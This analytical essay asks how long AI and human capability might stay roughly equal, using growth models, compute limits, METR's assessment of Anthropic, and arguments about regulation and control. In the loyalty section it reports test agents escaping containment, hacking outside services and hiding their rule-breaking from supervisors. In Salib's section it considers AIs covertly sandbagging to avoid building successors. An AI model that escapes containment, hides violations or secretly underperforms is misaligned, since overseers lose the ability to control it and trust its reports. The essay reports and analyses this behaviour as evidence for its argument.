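All these windows assume that a thousand AIs are worth a thousand people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that standard models of research make the same assumption about humans, with implausible results. In a standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

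Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, all of them necessary to some degree, and lets AI perform a share $\alpha$ of them. Humans have to do the rest. If the supply of AI labour becomes unlimited while the number of human researchers stays fixed, total research can rise to at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what the humans could do alone. Here $\sigma$ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited copies raise research output about sixfold. At 90 percent of tasks the limit is about 370-fold.

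AIs that are individually on par with humans could still lack an essential skill, such as choosing which problems to work on, and extra copies would then soon achieve little. But the limit on what copies can achieve rises steeply as the share of tasks left to humans shrinks. If AI matched people at every research task, the limit would disappear, and in Tadepalli's model AI and human labour would add together.

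Copies may also count for less than people because they duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for duplication by making the speed of progress proportional to $S^{\lambda}$, where $S$ is the number of researchers and $\lambda = 0.75$. A hundredfold increase in researchers then speeds up research only about thirtyfold.

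If duplication affects both humans and AIs in this way, the parity window for research results is $W/\lambda$, so five months becomes about seven. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication among humans is really a fall in average ability as more people enter research. The average ability of copies wouldn't fall as their number grew, though they might duplicate one another's work more than people with different educations do.

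A harsher assumption changes the result more. In a footnote that credits Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider progress proportional to $\ln S$, which applies if researchers do the most divisible work first and eventually have almost nothing useful left to do in parallel. Multiplying researchers by ten million would then speed up technological progress only about 13 times. Under this formula, with 25-fold annual growth, AIs working alone would reach twice the human rate of progress about five months after equality, instead of under three. They would reach ten times the human rate in just over four years, instead of nine months. Limits on parallel research could therefore keep the two rates within a factor of ten for years, but within a factor of two for only months. These limits would slow the growth of the AIs' lead but not reduce it, so they would not be a restoring force.

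### What happens when agents work together

For a single project, the classic limit is Amdahl's law. If a fraction $F$ of the work can be divided among $N$ agents, and coordination reduces their efficiency to $E$, then the speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-F) + F/(NE)}.$$

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which 80 percent of the work is divisible and coordination uses up a fifth of the agents' effort. Two agents finish 1.4 times as fast as one, eight finish about 3.1 times as fast, and no number of agents could finish more than five times as fast. If every agent thought ten times faster, the indivisible part would also go ten times faster, and the maximum would rise from 5 to 50 times the speed of one original agent.

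How much time agents lose to coordination depends on how they are organised. *Avalon-M1* (2026) models every channel between two agents as taking up a fixed fraction of each one's time. If that fraction is 1 percent and all agents talk to all others, useful work peaks at about 50 agents, who together do the work of 25, and 101 agents would spend all their time communicating. If they report through a hierarchy instead, the average agent loses less than 2 percent of its time however large the group becomes. That figure excludes delays caused by coordination, which the model counts separately. Still, the comparison suggests that an experiment with badly organised agents could greatly understate what a large AI workforce could do.

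Experiments so far show diminishing returns in small groups. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared four parallel agents with one on four research and optimisation tasks. The parallel agents did better on three, with a 21 percent higher average best score on a programming-contest problem, but gained nothing on the fourth, which involved improving a small language model. Progress also slowed as the agents' sessions grew longer, and communication didn't prevent this. On one task, a team that periodically cleared its accumulated history finished 15 percent ahead of the ordinary parallel agents. Part of the slowdown therefore seems to come from how agents handle long sessions, which developers could fix, rather than from the number of agents.

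*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) increased groups from 10 agents to 20. Total output generally rose for competent models, but efficiency per agent fell, from 45 to 18 percent for OpenAI's o3 and from 95 to 30 percent for GPT-5-mini. Those models are now old, and newer ones may cooperate better. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), adding agents made each one more efficient at first, until coordination overhead outweighed the gains. More structured communication reduced that overhead.

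None of this evidence comes from groups of anywhere near millions of agents, and it concerns groups working on a shared task. Much of the world's cognitive work consists of separate jobs, such as preparing tax returns or answering customers, which agents can do with little communication. For that work, the number of copies is a reasonable guide to output. It is a worse guide for research, where limits on parallel work could keep human and AI output within a factor of ten of each other for years after AIs had become far more numerous.

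### Work that waits for the world

Fast thinking also helps less when a job involves waiting. If half of a project's time is spent growing cells or testing a machine, an AI that thinks 50 times faster finishes the project only about twice as fast. Laboratories and equipment are another constraint, since each extra researcher adds less if the number of laboratories stays the same. Robots could eventually supply more physical labour and help build more robots, but Epoch AI expects that process to matter only after a large number of capable robots exist.

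MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these constraints will slow progress, but doubt they will prevent a century's worth of technological development in a decade. Fields such as mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, so they can advance even while medicine is held up. Where experiments are scarce, AIs could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research choosing and analysing them. This argument is strong for technology as a whole but weaker for any particular field. A human drug trial, for example, still takes as long as the drug takes to work, however many AIs helped to design it.

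## Whether AI research done by AI stops near human level

Copying AIs could end aggregate parity even if no AI ever became more capable than a skilled person. But AIs that match human researchers can also do AI research, and the better software they produce makes them better at it. In this software feedback loop, AI keeps improving without new hardware. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research also needs something that AI can't supply. Even then, the loop could slow down without stopping near the human level.

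### How the loop speeds up or slows down

Let $S$ be the level of AI software, meaning the number of AI researchers of a given quality that a fixed stock of chips can run. Let $R$ now stand for research effort instead of the ratio of AI to human capability. Economists who study innovation often use an equation of this form:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,R^{\lambda} S^{-\beta}.$$

Here $a$ is a constant, $\lambda$ measures how much progress speeds up when research effort rises, and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves. If AIs do all the research on fixed hardware, doubling $S$ doubles the number of researchers. $R$ is then proportional to $S$, so the growth rate is proportional to $S^{\lambda-\beta}$.

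Whether growth speeds up depends on the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, which is the number of times the software level $S$ doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each time $S$ doubles, the AIs supply twice as much research effort, but keeping growth at the same rate takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much. Growth therefore speeds up if $r = 1.2$, where the required effort rises by a factor of 1.8, and slows if $r = 0.7$, where it rises by a factor of 2.7.

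Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table covers the period after AI research effort matches human effort, assuming $\beta = 1$ and a first doubling that takes six months. Six months is slightly faster than the recent trend, since a common estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which implies a doubling every 7.6 months.

| Software level, relative to parity | $\lambda = 1.2$ (speeds up) | $\lambda = 1$ (steady) | $\lambda = 0.7$ (slows down) |
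|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| About 1,000 times (ten doublings) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 15 years |

The value of $r$ greatly affects how soon AI reaches a thousand times the human level, but has much less effect on how long it stays near parity. Even in the slowing loop, AI reaches ten times the human level in just over two years. For that to take fifty years with $\lambda = 0.7$, $\beta$ would have to be about 3.5, which gives an $r$ of 0.2.

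In this equation software never stops improving, however low $r$ is, although Cunningham and colleagues describe growth with a falling rate as "fizzling out". For improvement to stop, the model needs a limit on capability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds one by letting the productivity of research fall to zero as capability approaches the limit. The loop can then amplify improvements for a while before it fades. For AI to stay near parity, the limit would also have to be near the human level. Burtsev's scenarios put human-level AI halfway to the limit and superintelligence 80 percent of the way, though these positions are only illustrative.

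### Estimates of the returns to research

The simplest way to estimate $r$ uses two growth rates. If software improves at a steady rate, $R^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}$ must be constant. It follows that $\lambda g_R = \beta g_S$, where $g_R$ and $g_S$ are the growth rates of research effort and software, and therefore

$$r = \frac{g_S}{g_R}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so $r$ is about 1. The software figure comes from a 2024 study of how fast the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level has fallen. The effort figure is based on the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown by a factor of two to three a year, and the world's supply of AI chips, which has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

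Other estimates are higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites values of 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$, which make $r$ about 1.4. Each doubling would then take 76 percent as long as the one before, and ten doublings would take about two years if the first took six months. The value of $\lambda$ is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, even though researchers duplicate some of one another's work.

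Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges included values above and below 1, and they warn that the data on both research effort and its results are poor. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think the evidence suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of accelerating progress at roughly even, which seems about right given such weak evidence. The table suggests that parity would probably be short whether or not progress accelerates.

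These estimates of $r$ settle the question only if AI does all the research. While AI only assists, doubling the software level less than doubles research effort, so the feedback loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop's current strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that progress would accelerate, even without more staff or computing power, if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

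The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the model that Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is 9 percent per point, compounded, so the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

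The 15 percent threshold is also less certain than it looks, because estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from 2.5 to 10 times. If research effort still triples each year, these estimates imply very different thresholds.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research ($r$) | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18 percent |
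| 3 times | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13 percent |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7 percent |

With the highest estimate, a fourfold gain in productivity would already be enough, but staff may well have exaggerated the gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, instead uses Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. An exact doubling would be about 4 percent per point, too little for any row of the table. In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's group say that an acceleration might well die out but that they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

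Tadepalli adds a condition that applies until AI can do every research task. Better software has to let more copies run, and it also has to reduce the share of tasks that only humans can do. The returns on these two kinds of progress are

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} \quad \text{and} \quad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta},$$

where $\eta$ measures how fast the number of copies grows as software improves, $\mu$ measures how fast the human share shrinks, and $\sigma$ is again the ease of substituting one task for another. Both returns must exceed 1. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for $\sigma$ and with $\lambda$ equal to $\beta$, the human share has to fall by at least 24 percent with every doubling of software. Otherwise the loop slows down, however cheap copies become.

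### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

AI systems that do research need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. If the number of AI researchers grew a hundredfold while the number of chips stayed the same, each would have a hundredth as much computing power for experiments.

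How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Let $E$ be computing power for experiments and $L$ be research labour, both starting at 1 and contributing equally:

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

If $\rho = 0.5$, labour replaces experiments fairly easily, and a hundred times as much labour multiplies research effort by about 30. If $\rho = -1$, even unlimited labour only doubles it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates $\rho$ by fitting two models of this kind to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Cunningham's group, which includes Whitfill and Wu, calls the results inconclusive. The group suggests that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, or ask managers how much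 they would gain from doubling each.

A severe chip shortage would affect AI's long-run lead more than how long parity lasts. If the shortage stopped research effort from growing at all, then with $\beta = 1$, software would improve by the same amount every six months. AI would still reach twice the human level in six months and ten times in four and a half years, but a thousandfold lead would take about 500 years. A lack of chips could therefore prevent an explosion without making parity last long.

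Chips could create a real ceiling if better algorithms work only on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scales than at small ones. In an extreme version of this idea, capability is

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T,$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms achieve nothing until developers have more computing power. If AI reached human level with $A$ and $T$ about equal, and training compute then stopped growing, AI would stay near human level however good its research was.

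This is one of the few arguments that put a ceiling close to where AI first matches people. But it works only if computing power stops growing at just the right time, and in this model doubling $T$ would quadruple the ceiling. The evidence also has another explanation. Developers expected to have more computing power each year, so they may have looked for algorithms that suit larger runs and ignored others that would have made better use of the chips they had.

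The time it takes to train and test each new model also limits how fast AI research can improve AI. Burtsev defines $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ as the ratio of the extra research that an improvement makes possible to the rate at which research gets harder. Small gains grow from one generation of models to the next if this ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. However much research the AIs do, an initial gain can grow by a factor of at most $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ per development cycle. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the gain would take at least ten months to double. Burtsev also finds that improvements can build on one another across companies even if no company's own ratio exceeds 1. A company that limited its use of AI in research to keep its own ratio below 1 could still contribute to an acceleration if others copied its methods.

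### How much AI has accelerated research at Anthropic

The best evidence about a real feedback loop comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had access to the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with key staff.

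METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It estimated, very tentatively, that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

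Staff gave much higher figures for their own work, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR gave these answers little weight because staff had put little effort into them and one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's rate of progress. A 12-fold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be accurate if AI isn't speeding up the work that limits progress.

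The evidence for acceleration has weaknesses too. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to a different cause, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thought that causes other than AI's help played a large part in late 2025.

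Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration.

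Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety rules, has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. After reading the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In the reply ETV Bharat quotes, McCandlish didn't say whether it had, but promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, covering how fast its AI was progressing and where the company stood against the policy.

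A doubled rate of progress shows that AI is helping a lot, but not that $r$ is above 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which saved researchers time, including those at Xerox who were designing the next copier, yet photocopiers didn't go on improving ever faster. To tell whether Anthropic's loop can sustain itself, METR would need to know how much each new generation of models contributes to the next, separately from growth in staff and chips. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power for the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in this conclusion.

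### Ideas getting harder to find

Sceptics point out that each gain in AI has cost more than the last. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) compares yearly spending on AI research and development with scores on MMLU, a wide-ranging multiple-choice test. Spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain in scores fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The paper argues that if AI were improving itself, each advance should take less effort, so the rising cost refutes the idea of an intelligence explosion.

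The test scores are weak evidence, because a model that already answers nine questions in ten correctly can't gain another 16 points. Rising costs also follow from the growth equation whenever $\beta$ is positive, even if progress is accelerating. With $r = 1.2$, each doubling raises the effort needed to keep the same pace by a factor of 1.8, but it also doubles the effort available. The sceptics would need to show that difficulty rises faster than AI's contribution to research.

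History gives them some support. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. But better AI, unlike better seeds, can do the research that leads to further improvements. Past industries show that $\beta$ is probably large, but $\beta$ alone doesn't determine $r$.

AI may soon exhaust the kinds of improvement it is good at finding. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, training would become only twice as efficient overall. Some processes also have their own limits. A program that already uses 50 percent of its chips' capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates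 and then slows until AI learns to improve whatever is holding progress back.

A spurt could end near human level, but human researchers would still be improving the other processes. AI is also getting better at work that once seemed to need human judgement. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research project. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and by April 2026 a newer model did so 64 percent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar shift in coding, from chatbots that supplied short snippets to agents that write and edit entire files.

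### Learning from human data

Language models first learn from text that people wrote, so a model might never become much better than the people it imitates. If so, AI researchers would soon use up what can be learned from human writing, and better algorithms would only bring AI to the same limit sooner. *Intermediate Superintelligence* observed that the models of its time relied almost entirely on patterns in their training data. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of what looks like progress in algorithms is progress in data. If he is right, the limit would take effect sooner, unless AI could also produce better data.

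A model trained by imitation can come to know more than any one person, because it learns from many people at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that by early 2023 language models had more general knowledge than any living person. Models can also learn by practice, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself. Practice works wherever a computer can check the answer, and AI can help build the exercises. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally outperform people on optimization problems even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, though the models still do poorly at complex debugging.

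The argument is harder to answer for work that no computer can score, such as running an organisation or deciding which scientific questions matter. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which are enough to sustain the feedback loop in which AI improves algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI could therefore become far better than people at AI research and mathematics while staying close to them in management or politics, where suitable data is lacking. This seems the most plausible way for rough parity to last in part of society. It might not last long even there, because AI researchers could discover methods of learning from a few examples, as people do, which would reduce the need for data everywhere.

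*Intermediate Superintelligence* suggests a limit unrelated to data. In complex problems, possibilities multiply so fast that extra intelligence may achieve little, and humans may already be near that point. Even in chess, computers mostly choose the same openings that people have used for decades. But small differences in move quality can be decisive, as the engines' lead over human champions shows.

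The brain's efficiency suggests that AI software can still improve a lot. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that a human's lifetime learning takes the equivalent of about $10^{24}$ computing operations. If the first AI as capable as a person took $10^{29}$ operations to train, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient than a human's learning, leaving room for almost 17 doublings in efficiency before software matched the brain. The limit on software efficiency could be higher still, since brains learn from much less data than would be best for their size and can't use some methods available to computers.

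If the loop were equally likely to stop at any point in those 17 doublings, it would have about a 6 percent chance of stopping within a factor of two of where it began and about a 20 percent chance of stopping within a factor of ten. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows where the limit is and efficiency isn't the same as capability. But someone who expects AI to stop near human level needs a specific reason to think the limit is there.

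### Why an AI might not want a more capable successor

The growth equation assumes that AIs are willing to do research. Peter Salib, a law professor, questions this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. People worry about building an AI more capable than themselves because they can't be sure it will share their goals. Salib argues that an AI with its own goals would have the same worry about a more capable successor, which might pursue different goals and have the power to achieve them. An AI that understood this would have a reason not to improve itself rapidly.

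A simple calculation shows when the reason is strong. Suppose the AI expects to achieve a value of 1 by its own goals if nothing changes, $k$ if it builds a successor that shares those goals, and nothing if the successor doesn't share them. If the chance of failure is $q$, building the successor is worthwhile only when

$$(1-q)\,k > 1.$$

If an AI's attempt to build a successor had an even chance of failing, the successor would have to achieve more than twice as much as the AI could alone to justify the risk. An AI that was already doing well by its own standards might reasonably decline to build one.

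Competition from other developers weakens this reason. Let $p$ be the chance that another developer soon builds a more capable AI that leaves the current AI with nothing. The value of waiting then falls from 1 to $1-p$. If $p$ is larger than $q$, building a successor is better than waiting, even if the successor would achieve no more than the current AI could today. AIs might avoid this race by agreeing to hold back, but each would have to trust the others, including those at rival companies.

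Companies also decide what research their AIs do. METR found that AI was speeding up work at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, so one model's reluctance to help build a successor would matter only if it could refuse or secretly do poor work. Developers would try to train that behaviour away or switch to a more willing model. Many AI systems may also have no lasting goals that a successor could threaten.

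An AI might also learn how to pass its goals on to a successor. It could inspect its own workings more closely than people can inspect a brain, make small changes and test each one before going further. Such gradual changes would support Salib's argument against rapid improvement, but over enough steps the AI could still move far beyond human level. AIs' reluctance to improve themselves would be greatest where alignment is hardest and would fade as they got better at alignment. Even a very cautious AI would have less to fear from copies of itself running on faster chips, because their goals would be much closer to its own. Enough of these copies could end aggregate parity.

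## What could hold AI capability near the human level

If AI research doesn't stop by itself near the human level, rough parity can last only if something else slows AI down or makes people more capable. The candidates are physical limits, ways for humans to keep up, slow adoption under human control, and laws or treaties. None of these would clearly push AI and human capability back toward parity if they diverged. Physical limits and slow adoption mostly delay AI, while laws and treaties could hold it near the human level.

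### Chips, energy and slow experiments

A shortage of chips or electricity would lengthen the parity window without pulling the ratio back towards one, but limited resources could eventually stop growth altogether. Suppose AI capability $A$ grows as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = aA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right),$$

where $K$ is the most that the available energy and materials can support. Growth slows as $A$ approaches $K$, and if a shock pushed $A$ above $K$, it would fall back. This is a restoring force, but it pulls AI towards $K$, and nothing ties $K$ to the human level. If the world's power supply could support AI with 100 times human capability, the ratio would settle at 100. $K$ also rises whenever someone builds a power station or finds a more efficient algorithm.

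Governments can impose a physical limit by law. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). But better software would let the existing data centres run more AIs each year. If it tripled the number each year, AI would go from half of human output to twice human output in about 15 months, even with no new chips.

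Slow experiments come closer to keeping AI near the human level, because waiting for results limits how much faster than people an AI can finish the same project. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare two cases in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better software, but this took more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely put thousands of cars on the road while they still drove badly.

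The time experiments take limits only the speed of a single project. An AI could run many experiments at once or replace some of them with simulations.

### Better tools and better brains

Aguirre proposes giving people better tools instead of building AIs as capable as people. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, argues that we don't need a server farm full of digital geniuses because AI can help the millions of talented people who already exist do more.

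Suppose a person's output with AI tools grows as $A^{\theta}$, where $A$ is AI capability and $\theta$ measures how much of each improvement in AI the person can use. The ratio of the output of an AI working alone to that of a person with tools then grows at the rate $(1-\theta)a$, where $a$ is the growth rate of $A$. If $\theta = 0.5$ and AI capability grows fivefold a year, the period when the two are within a factor of two of each other doubles from 10 months to about 21.

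If $\theta = 1$, the window never closes. But people can reach $\theta = 1$ just by doing whatever the AI recommends, in which case they contribute nothing and the team is exactly as capable as the AI alone. Partnerships between humans and chess engines ended roughly this way. Tools can keep a team level with an AI long after the human in the team has fallen behind, but they preserve a real human role only if a rule stops people from letting the AI work alone.

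Enhancement would raise human capability itself, but genetic enhancement is far too slow. If generations were 25 years apart and AI improved by only 10 percent a year, each generation would have to be about 11 times as capable as its parents to keep pace. Drugs or brain implants could work on adults, and people might use more of them as AI pulled ahead, but no known treatment comes close to stabilizing a ratio of AI to human capability that would otherwise grow fivefold a year. An implant that connected a brain to an AI would have the same problem as other AI tools.

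A computer emulation of a human brain would gain as much as an AI from being copied and run on faster chips. It would still fall behind as AI software improved, unless someone rewrote the emulation too. After enough rewriting, it might no longer count as human.

### AIs that act for people

People might not need to keep up with AI if capable AIs looked after their interests. Keep The Future Human proposes AI assistants with a fiduciary duty to their users, like a lawyer's duty to a client. These assistants would put a user's interests above those of the company that supplied them.

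Let $\ell$ be the fraction of total AI capability that is loyal to humans, and let $H$ be human capability. The ratio of the other AIs to humans and their loyal AIs is

$$R = \frac{(1-\ell)A}{H + \ell A},$$

which approaches $(1-\ell)/\ell$ as AI becomes much more capable than people. Human capability drops out of the result. AI could become a million times as capable as humans and the balance would hold, provided that $\ell$ stayed the same. To stay within a factor of two, $\ell$ has to be between one third and two thirds. Above that, humans and their AIs have the upper hand, and below it the other AIs do.

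Loyalty could change faster than capability does. Copies of one model share the same training, so a single fault could affect all of them. If $\ell$ fell from 0.9 to 0.1, $R$ would rise from 0.11 to 9 without any AI becoming more capable. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for answers to their assigned task, not trying to take power, but they acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions and tried to hide it.

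People would also find it harder to check an AI's loyalty as the gap widened, so they might have each AI supervise a slightly stronger one. Aguirre compares this to a fern that persuades a first-grader to look after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes instructions for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Whether the company then does what the fern wants depends on whether its leaders care about ferns, and hardly at all on the instructions. Even if each handover had a 95 percent chance of preserving the original wishes, a chain of 15 would have only a 46 percent chance of preserving them.

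The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi explains that Barak wants aligned AIs to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. But this would itself require capping the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

### AI as a "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, and a tool that people can and should keep under control. They think it's a mistake to treat AI as something like a separate species whose capability we should compare with our own, and they regard superintelligence, as people usually describe it, as incoherent. In their view, power depends more on who controls AI and what they let it do than on what it could do.

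"AI as Normal Technology" argues mainly that methods, applications and adoption move at different speeds. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had hardly affected productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they saw much benefit. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on doctors having already suspected sepsis.

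Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that tests can show when AI has reached parity. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but that forecast measures parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Passing exams doesn't show that AI can replace a professional. When AI takes over a task, the task becomes cheap and people move to other tasks, including supervising AI.

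The argument from slow adoption doesn't depend on AI methods improving slowly, and its proponents don't claim that progress will ever stop. Slow adoption therefore only delays the end of rough parity. Human control could last longer, but only as long as somebody keeps exercising it.

Regulation that follows accidents might act more like a restoring force, though it may come too late. After the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced automatic halts in trading. If more capable AI caused more accidents and each led to tighter rules, the rules would constrain AI more as it pulled ahead. But Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. A ratio growing fivefold a year would grow about 280-fold in that time.

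Evidence from 2026 supports the part of the view about adoption. Agents still fail at many everyday tasks, and AI's record on real work in companies lags well behind its benchmark results. But AI companies are an important exception. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merges into its systems. A company that uses its own AI for research doesn't have to wait for hospitals, factories or regulators, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to slow the feedback loop.

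The claim about control has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that those models also got into four other online services, that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems from test environments, and that a Meta model hacked another company. The Meta incident followed a misconfigured test, a kind of mistake that ordinary engineering can prevent. Still, developers who can't reliably contain a model during testing have less control than Narayanan and Kapoor assume.

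Control also depends on governments wanting to use it. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The normal-technology view gives good reason to expect AI's economic influence to lag behind its capability. Humans could therefore keep their power for some time after AI had passed them, but the lag wouldn't keep AI's capability near theirs.

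### How falling training costs erode a compute cap

The most direct way to limit AI capability is to limit the computing power used to train it. Governments can count chips more easily than they can measure intelligence. The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the largest training runs use more than $10^{25}$ of them.

The trouble is that better algorithms let developers do more with less. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year. If an AI would take $C_0$ FLOP to train today, it would take $C_0/3^t$ after $t$ years. A fixed cap of $C_{\max}$ therefore keeps it out of reach for

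$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/C_{\max})}{\ln 3} \ \text{years}.$$

Suppose training an AI as good as the best human researchers would take $10^{27}$ FLOP today, and governments cap training at $10^{24}$ FLOP, a thousandth of that. If the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, it would reach the cap after 6.3 years, and anyone could then train the AI without breaking the rule.

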